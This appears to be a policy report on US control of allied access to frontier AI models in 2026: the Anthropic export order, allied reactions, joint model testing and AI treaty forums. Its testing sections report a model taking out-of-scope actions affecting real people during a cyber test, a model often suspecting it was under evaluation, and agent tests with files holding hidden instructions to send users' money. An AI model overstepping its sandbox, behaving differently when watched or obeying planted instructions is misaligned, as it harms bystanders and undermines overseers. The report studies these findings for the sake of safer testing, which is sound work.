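A government can order a developer to stop serving a hosted model within hours, but it cannot take back chips that have already been sold. The US government issued such an order in June 2026, and it applied to allies along with everyone else. The government withdrew the order after 18 days and has since relied mostly on requests to the companies, which are harder for allies to see or challenge.

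### Project Glasswing

Until June, Anthropic decided for itself which foreigners could use its most capable models. On 7 April it announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not put the model on general sale, but gave early access through Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

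Descriptions of the programme's size differ because it grew in stages. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 12 organisations at the launch, including Anthropic itself. The 11 outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, are all based in the United States. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations without naming them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the initial group at roughly 50 and adds about 150 organisations on 2 June, for a total of about 200. The widely repeated figure of "more than 15 countries" refers only to the newcomers, and Anthropic did not list the countries. Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so fewer than 200 organisations were probably using the model in early June.

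Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible test for a security programme, but it gave allied governments no special claim to access. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* reports that EU institutions openly demanded access while only a few countries, including Britain, could run evaluations. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it within days.

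### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The department acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, a problem that Anthropic considered minor. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required an individual licence for any export "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026),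 a note from the British law firm Bristows, still described the security concern as unclear on 15 June. A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

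| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5? | Who could use Mythos 5? |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign employees |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about foreign partners |

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) puts the number at more than 100, and Chatham House notes that all of them were American. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption covered their foreign employees and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A Polish engineer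 at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 even though Poland's cyber-defence agency could not.

The department withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's safeguards, which also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests, and had promised the US government expanded early access to future models for testing. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve them, but said it was still coordinating with the government on their access.

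### Is a model's answer an export?

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) calls the June order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the is-informed letter, which applied to Anthropic alone:

- **Emerging technology:** section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
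- **Military intelligence:** section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both grounds are open to challenge. The Act requires controls on emerging technology to go through an interagency and public notice process, and in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. On the second ground, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement unprecedented.

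It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything, since the models' weights and source code stayed on its servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export, the kind that can happen inside the United States, requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that merely being able to access technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

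The government's best reply is probably that distillation turns access into a slow release of the model. The Harvard essay answers that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with a lot of effort. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not turn ordinary use of a model into a release. This argument is strong under the existing regulations but weaker as a case for what the law should be, because distilling a valuable model may be far more worthwhile than reconstructing an ordinary program.

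The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another possibility, that individual answers could count as controlled technology. A detailed answer about designing a controlled missile component might qualify. That theory could justify blocking particular answers, but the June letter restricted whole models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued the government on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the department's powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The department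 can therefore rely on the same legal theory again, and a future challenger could also struggle to get a ruling if the restriction ends within weeks.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS, once it has identified the technical features that concern it, could publish a control in the EAR's holding category for newly controlled technology. This would be more predictable, because an allied government could work out in advance which models were likely to need a licence.

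### Protests at the G7

G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days after the order. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, avoided blaming Washington. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, but he added that countries would be doing something wrong if they failed to diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that he also warned of "model risk", a term banks use for the danger of relying on a model that fails. Eight days before the order, Canada had launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy that included plans for a national supercomputer.

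The French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Newsday (2026). He asked for smooth cooperation between governments' security agencies and promised more money for French AI in case that cooperation broke down. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* treated the cut-off as proof that the long-feared "kill switch" was real, and called for European digital autonomy that remained open to partners.

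The European Commission accepted that the models raised serious security concerns. But its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, objected that emergency measures should not discriminate against Washington's partners, according to *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026). *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the order came as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, and was a blow to Europeans who wanted closer ties with Washington.

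Britain said the least in public. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the record of a House of Lords debate on 16 June, a minister stressed that AISI had tested both models before release and that the government was in touch with Washington, but declined to discuss American export decisions. One peer complained that Anthropic had received less than 90 minutes' notice, while another defended the US government for acting urgently on a security flaw with the laws it had. Chandler (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* that Britain and the EU were privately lobbying for exemptions, and cites reports that the Trump administration would refuse the British request. Britain had not received an exemption despite years of close cooperation on testing.

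Macron wanted the G7 to agree on access through "trusted partners". Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he led talks on the idea with other leaders and technology executives. Macron said he had made a forceful plea for access, but RUSI, a London defence think tank, says in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the leaders did not discuss the order with the companies. The talks produced no binding commitment.

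### Requests instead of orders

While Anthropic was negotiating over its models, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed and announced a limited preview on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

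An ally has even less guidance on how to seek access when the US government makes a request to a company than when it sends an is-informed letter. The letter to Anthropic at least cited legal provisions, and a company could apply for a licence or go to court. The request to OpenAI had no published criteria, and a foreign ministry that wanted GPT-5.6 could not tell whether to lobby OpenAI, the Commerce Department or the White House.

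Before NATO's Ankara summit on 7 and 8 July, The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Politico, reported that European allies were frustrated by the policy changes and were building their own military AI. An official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus, and predicted that they would talk on the sidelines. The State Department's cyber bureau was not sending anyone because of a reorganisation. Jeanne Shaheen, a US senator, said she was going partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access. The allies still needed American consent to use the most capable models, whatever their leaders declared in Ankara about adopting AI.

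Later in July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House would have to approve the organisations in Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, one of the two said the approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies' participation is "voluntary".

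These accounts are compatible, because a company may be legally free to refuse a request and still have strong reasons to agree, especially a month after the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's best models. RUSI makes a similar point about the executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary government testing before release. RUSI also argues that shared standards for access would help companies resist pressure, because each must now negotiate alone. But the public evidence for routine vetting of partner lists comes from anonymous sources, and it is unclear how often, if ever, the White House has rejected a foreign organisation.

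The policy also had critics close to the president. On the day of the CNBC report, the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out and matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior AI adviser, wrote that the rest of the world would not play by American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

### Allied governments in December 2026

As of December, allied governments can buy the leading public models like any other customer, but the versions with the fewest safeguards are still restricted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.1, released in September, as available only to a small set of vetted organisations. In October Anthropic began moving Glasswing members into a larger programme with three tiers of access, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work. No ally has announced a binding American promise that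 its access will continue.

Britain has stayed close to Washington, with mixed results. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites press reports that the White House blocked AISI's early access to new models in September and restored it in October after British lobbying. Canada has put more effort into independence. Carney made a digital sovereignty announcement in Montreal in late October, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes a strategy of domestic capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues. The EU also wants more technological independence, but Bertuzzi reports that its member states disagree about how far to go and how much to spend.

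Carney's larger proposal is for "middle powers" to work together. These are countries such as Canada, France, Britain and Japan, which have money and expertise but cannot match the United States or China. He made the general case for such coalitions at Davos in January, and McElroy (2026), in *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI*, sees the same thinking behind Carney's visit to Europe in September. Britain had already shown some interest in April, when its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it would work on AI security with middle powers including France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help.

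The main argument for a coalition is scale. Brookings argues that separate national projects costing a few billion dollars each are unlikely to change the strategic balance, though it concedes that no coalition could match the superpowers' spending. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, set a more modest aim at the G7, urging democracies to produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the best. The second-best model would give allies a substitute good enough for many purposes if Washington cut them off.

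Members of a coalition would still need American-designed chips, and each would want the jobs and data centres at home. They also disagree about how much to distance themselves from Washington, and Carney has kept both options open. When Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition at the G7, he agreed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. For the next few years, middle powers may get more from negotiating together over access than from trying to build a rival to Mythos. The terms they would get are uncertain, and *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) sets out four scenarios.

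### Choices for the government that controls access

A government can restrict access to a hosted model by users' nationality, by a list of approved institutions, or by intended use. It also has to decide how much notice to give and whether to exempt allies.

Nationality is a poor basis for restricting an online service. Most services do not ask for a passport, and a passport would not reveal whether someone was working for a hospital or an intelligence agency. In June Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so an order against foreign users also cut off Americans. Greenberg Traurig points out that a customer's foreign employees may also use a model without knowing it, through an internal tool that sends requests to it automatically. Developers could check every user's nationality in advance, but they would have to collect identity documents from a vast number of people, and a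 spy could still use somebody else's account.

A list of institutions is much easier to enforce. Anthropic already knew its Glasswing partners, and the June exemption let it begin restoring Mythos 5 to a defined group without checking each employee's nationality. Lists work less well for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and they tend to favour organisations that already have the government's attention. The June list left out every foreign institution, although officials could have started with the partners Anthropic had recently selected in more than 15 countries.

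A test based on purpose addresses the actual danger most directly, but purpose is difficult to verify. A bank and a thief looking for flaws in the bank's software may ask the model very similar questions. The developer can require proof that an applicant owns the system, limit the work to that system and watch for suspicious use. Purpose played some part in the June decision, since Anthropic described the approved organisations as ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but a foreign electricity company with the same purpose did not qualify. Anthropic's new tiers rely more on the type of work. RUSI is concerned that, in all such schemes, outsiders often cannot see who sets the criteria or how to appeal.

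Giving notice carries some risk, because a hostile user could spend the remaining time collecting answers or planning attacks. But the June order gave almost no notice, which left Anthropic no time to separate its customers. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick wanted to know whether he had first asked the company to fix the problem voluntarily. A government could suspend suspicious accounts at once and give known institutions a week to switch to another model. If the danger is too urgent for that, the government should be able to tell allied governments why, in confidence if necessary.

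In June, being in AUKUS, Five Eyes or NATO made no difference. An exemption for allies could cover either their citizens or their institutions. Exempting all British and French citizens would have left Anthropic with the same problem of checking passports. Exempting named defence ministries, cyber security agencies and electricity companies would have been more practical. Each added institution creates another place where an attacker might steal a password, so the US government would want evidence of good security.

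### Choices for the government that depends on it

A second US supplier protects an ally from one company's mistakes but may offer little protection from the US government. Within two weeks of restricting Anthropic's models, the administration had asked OpenAI to hold back its own. A supplier in another country, such as Mistral in France, gives better protection if its models are good enough. Open-weight models are another option, and RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A defence ministry may not trust a Chinese model with its networks, and one peer in the Lords debate dismissed the idea.

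The simplest fallback in June was an older Anthropic model, since the order affected only the two newest. Greenberg Traurig warns that switching still takes work. An organisation has to find every tool that uses the restricted model, including any that upgrade automatically to the latest version, and may have to repeat its own tests on the replacement. An ally that relies on AI to protect a power grid should practise switching before it has to do so at short notice.

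A domestic model is the most expensive protection against losing access. Britain is spending £1.6 billion on what it calls sovereign AI, including £1.1 billion for hardware. The minister told the Lords that the aim was to gain leverage by supplying what other countries need, and that sovereignty was not only about controlling models. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, argued that the institute could lead the training of a British model for millions of pounds instead of billions. RUSI reports that a group of companies, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, is planning a "fully sovereign" British frontier model.

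A cheap national model might be adequate for translating documents or answering questions about public services, but it would be much less likely to replace Mythos 5 in finding software flaws, the work that made allies anxious in June. The cut-off gave governments a strong political reason to fund domestic models, but it is weak evidence that those models will be good enough. An ally should decide which tasks it must be able to do without American help and fund those first.

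Contracts offer the least protection against this kind of order, because a supplier cannot promise to disobey its own government. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, and lost access anyway. A contract can still require the supplier to warn customers as soon as it receives an order, keep an older model available, return their data and refund their payments. RUSI notes that Microsoft has gone further by promising European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services there. A lawsuit would probably have been too slow in June. Legion sued 11 days after the order, and the department lifted the restrictions a week later.

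Allied governments could ask the United States to promise to consult them before restricting a model that their public services use, or to leave an agreed list of institutions connected during any suspension. A company cannot make either promise. The United States would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, which allies would need to negotiate carefully because the administration presented the June order as an urgent matter of national security.

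## Testing models together before release

Allied governments want to know what a frontier model can do before anyone starts using it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest record of testing models for this purpose. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it evaluated more than 30 advanced models in about two years. Most of them came from American companies that had no obligation to cooperate. In September 2026, the White House interrupted the arrangement with a request to two of those companies.

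### What testers need

Testers can measure the most a model can do only if the developer supplies a version with its safeguards off, as in the Kimi K3 comparison. They also need time and computing power, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that testers were short of both.

A model without safeguards has to run somewhere secure, as AISI discovered when it tested Mythos 5. It gave the model a "capture the flag" exercise, which involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

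AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its work around the end of September, after tightening control of internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designed the tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer would be reckless to hand over a model like Mythos 5 without asking about such precautions.

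Some testers need security clearance because they have to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen would help someone build a weapon, and part of the knowledge needed to do that is secret. A tester's nationality can also matter. During the June access ban, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to let a British tester use Mythos 5.

The parties also have to agree on who sees the results. The developer usually wants time to fix a weakness before anyone publishes it, while the tester's government may want to warn its hospitals and banks immediately. Secrecy markings can prevent sharing even between close allies. If a US agency marked its results NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals), it could not show them to AISI, even if AISI had tested the same model.

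### Agreements that depend on goodwill

In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum under which their two institutes would develop tests together. That August the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year the institutes had jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings on both.

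Both institutes originally had "AI Safety Institute" in their names. They dropped the word "safety" in 2025, when the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 the American institute had apparently changed its name again. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

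AISI has since added other partners. It has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. But Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, notes that the leading companies voluntarily let AISI test their models. AISI has no legal right to require a company to continue.

### An international network of institutes

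AISI and CAISI also belong to a network that nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

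Most of the network's members are US allies, but the network is not a military alliance. Singapore works closely with American forces but has no defence treaty with the United States. Kenya has been a "major non-NATO ally" since 2024, a status that brings some privileges in military trade but no promise of defence. China is not a member of the network and set up its own AI safety association in 2025.

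The network has published three joint tests. The United States, Britain and Singapore ran a pilot in November 2024, and the second exercise, in 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules in languages from Cantonese to Telugu. The third, also in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a web browser. The United States was not among the participants in the second or third exercise. The table shows what each member did in the third, according to the exercise's own report and to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

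| Member | US treaty ally? | Role in the test of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | Led the cyber tests and ran models |
| Australia | Yes | Ran models in the cyber tests |
| France | Yes | Contributed tasks and ran its own variations |
| South Korea | Yes | Ran its own variations |
| Japan | Yes | Helped analyse results |
| Canada | Yes | Helped analyse the cyber results |
| European Union | Not a state, but 23 of its 27 members are in NATO | Ran models in the cyber tests |
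| Singapore | No | Led the fraud and data-leak tests and ran models |
| Kenya | No | Wrote ten fraud tasks and helped analyse results |
| United States | – | Did not take part, though the cyber tests used CAISI's software |

The strand of *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) on fraud and data leaks tested two models on 158 tasks in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The models acted as agents using simulated tools. Two other models judged their actions, and people then checked the judgements.

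The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. Refusing or bungling a harmless task also counted as a failure, so the failure rates do not measure how often the models did harm. In English, the agent failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because it could not carry them out.

The results for the AI judges are more useful to an institute with a small budget. The judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, usually because they were too lenient. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that used AI judges to save money would therefore tend to overrate a model's safety, especially in languages that the judge handled badly.

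In the cyber strand, the British, Australian and EU institutes ran two open models through 119 hacking exercises with the same settings, then changed one setting at a time, such as the tools the model had or how much text it could process before it had to stop. Two institutes can get different scores for the same model just because they set up the test differently. An ally needs to know how large that effect is before it relies on somebody else's score.

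These exercises were meant to improve testing methods and are no substitute for early access to a new model. They also left some members dependent on others. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, and found no record of Canada or Kenya running one in any of the three. Canada is rich, so a lack of money does not fully explain this, and it may have chosen to specialise. But a member that only writes tasks or analyses results cannot repeat the test if the leader loses interest.

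### The White House steps in

On 22 September 2026, the day Britain and the United States announced their partnership on AI and autonomy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI new models until US agencies had tested them. According to Stan, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

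A senior US official told Politico the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the United States should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the request affected the three models released on 22 September. Anthropic had already withheld a fourth. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported on 9 September that the company had released Mythos 5.1 the week before without giving it to AISI, which had never happened before. Yet AISI tested OpenAI's Astra the week Mythos 5.1 came out. Perhaps US agencies had already finished with Astra, or the two companies interpreted the policy differently.

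The official's reason makes some sense for a model that can find flaws in software, since a government would want to repair its own systems before more people have the tool. A short American head start would allow that. But companies release models soon after testing them, so an institute that has to wait may not get to test a model before its release.

Keeping models from AISI also does little to prevent theft from the companies themselves. Butcher quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, as saying that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

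Mythos 5.1 was probably the biggest loss. Anthropic designed it for cybersecurity and the life sciences, two of the fields where a dangerous ability matters most, and at first offered it only to American organisations. AISI could use the other three models after their release, like any customer, but only with the safeguards on and too late to influence the release. AISI had itself paused its riskiest cyber tests until about the end of September, so it could not have tested Mythos 5.1 fully even with access.

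On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher says the reversal restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that it followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reports describe permission for developers to cooperate with AISI, which does not guarantee Britain access in the future.

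### What early access reveals

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, is the clearest sign that access did resume. It draws on tests that included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. The report covers monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something it should not. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, and can block an action before it causes harm.

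*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the report, found that many of the properties that monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In AISI's tests, the early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This does not prove that the model would have behaved worse without that suspicion, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

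AISI would have struggled to do this work as an ordinary customer. Customers often see only a summary of a model's reasoning, which can leave out a sentence about whether the model is being tested. AISI also needs to test successive models to see a trend, so every model it misses leaves a gap in the data.

Allies without an institute like AISI also benefit from this testing. A defence ministry that plans to let AI agents work on its networks now has reason to limit what the agents can reach, instead of relying on a monitor to notice every bad decision. The ministry can act on this finding without access to Mythos 5.2, though the testers needed access to discover it.

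### Secrecy in Washington

Allies know much less about what US agencies find in the voluntary testing that the executive order of 2 June set up. The framework that followed in August is unpublished, and the government has told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. In 2024, anyone could read what CAISI's predecessor found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Some secrecy is sensible. Criminals could learn from a detailed review of Mythos 5 which networks it breaks into most easily, and China would learn how far ahead the best American models are. Publishing the test questions would also spoil them, because developers might train future models on the answers, deliberately or not. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises an argument from the Canadian institute, which favours maximum transparency but would still withhold sensitive test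 data on weapons and hacking, and details of how to defeat safeguards. AISI shared most of its early results only with governments and AI companies.

These reasons apply much more to detailed results than to the framework. The US could tell an ally which kinds of model its agencies review, how long a review takes and what happens if a model does badly, while revealing nothing about any particular model. Without that information, a British official cannot tell whether a late model is still under US review or whether the US government has decided to withhold it from Britain.

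The United States could reduce this drawback by sharing its reviews with allies in confidence, under a REL TO marking. Britain might not mind much, since it could compare the reviews with its own tests. Smaller allies would have to take the results on trust, and they have a reason to hesitate. PBS News reported that officials at the US institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the institute's independence. An ally may reasonably wonder whether a favourable review reflects the evidence or the administration's wish to see an American product succeed.

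### What could also go to rivals

The network's members have not agreed on how much to publish. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agree that tests should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but leave open what evaluators should keep private. Anything they publish also reaches China, so they are partly deciding what rivals may know.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) assesses areas of research by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. The two areas that looked most suitable were shared protocols, such as agreed testing procedures, and verification mechanisms, which let one side check another's claims about its AI, ideally without seeing the model itself.

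Applying the same considerations to the work of AISI and the network gives roughly this result:

| Finding or material | Share it with a rival? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| How to record tests and report uncertainty | Yes | Improves testing without describing any particular model |
| How to contain an agent during a test | Mostly | Fewer escapes benefit everyone, but the layout of the tester's own network should stay secret |
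| A warning that models increasingly recognise tests | Yes | Developers everywhere may face the problem |
| Scores on dangerous tasks | Only for models that anyone can download | Scores for an unreleased model show how far ahead its developer is |
| Techniques for getting a model's best performance | With care | They can make the model more useful for harmful work too |
| Working methods of defeating safeguards | No, except to the developer of the affected model | An attacker could use them at once |
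| Access to an unreleased model | No | The rival could use it, or train its own model on the answers |

The techniques in the fifth row are the hardest to classify. A tester who gives a model too little time or poor tools will underestimate what it can do, so good tests depend on knowing how to get the most out of a model. The network's first guidance document, completed in 2026, covers this subject and is public. Its advice is probably general enough to be harmless, but publishing a method that made a model much better at hacking could do harm, even if safety researchers invented it.

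Monitoring raises a similar problem. If AISI found a better way to catch misbehaving agents, a rival's armed forces could use it to make their own agents more dependable. The United States and its allies might still prefer that to a rival deploying agents that nobody could control. Whether to share would depend on the method. A technique for spotting when an agent exceeds its instructions would be easier to share than one tailored to a weapon.

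AISI's August incident is an easier case. A Chinese laboratory that tests hacking agents could make the same mistake, and the victims might be in any country. The laboratory can avoid the mistake by restricting internet access and watching the tests live, which AISI has already advised publicly. It does not need the transcripts of Mythos 5's nine runs, which might show it how to attack other victims.

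## Agreeing rules with states outside the alliance

Allies can agree among themselves how to test an AI model or when a drone may fire, but their agreement does not restrain Russia or China. A government that wants to restrain its rivals has to negotiate rules in a forum open to all states. This report calls that the universal treaty approach, whether or not the resulting rules are legally binding. Several international forums now deal with AI, though a few are not fully open. None of them limits compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, or decides who may use a frontier model.

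| Forum | What does it cover? | Who has joined? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | Autonomous weapons | 128 countries, including the US, Russia and China | Its older protocols do; it has none on AI |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | Autonomous weapons; military AI | 164 and 167 votes in favour in December 2025 | No |
| REAIM summits | All military uses of AI | About 60 countries in 2023 and in 2024, 35 in 2026 | No |
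| Political Declaration on military AI | Military AI and autonomy | 58 countries by late 2024, without Russia or China | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Civilian AI | 40 experts on the panel; any UN member can attend the dialogue | No |
| Council of Europe AI convention | AI and human rights, leaving out national defence | Signatories include the US, Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan | Yes, once a country has ratified it and it is in force |

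### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Since 2014, its members have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording let countries work on a text without deciding whether it would become a treaty.

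Most supporters of a treaty want to ban weapons that nobody can use lawfully, for example because their effects are unpredictable, and to restrict the rest by limiting their targets or how long they operate. China has proposed a much narrower ban, on weapons that, among other things, no human can stop after launch. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so they would give up little by accepting the ban.

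The Netherlands chaired the expert group and revised the draft from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries agreed. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and asks in its subtitle whether this was "consensus without agreement".

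The review conference that November had to decide what to do with the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank over five days:

1. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority nevertheless came out in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
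2. By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed words, surrounded all the operative parts of the proposal. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
3. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
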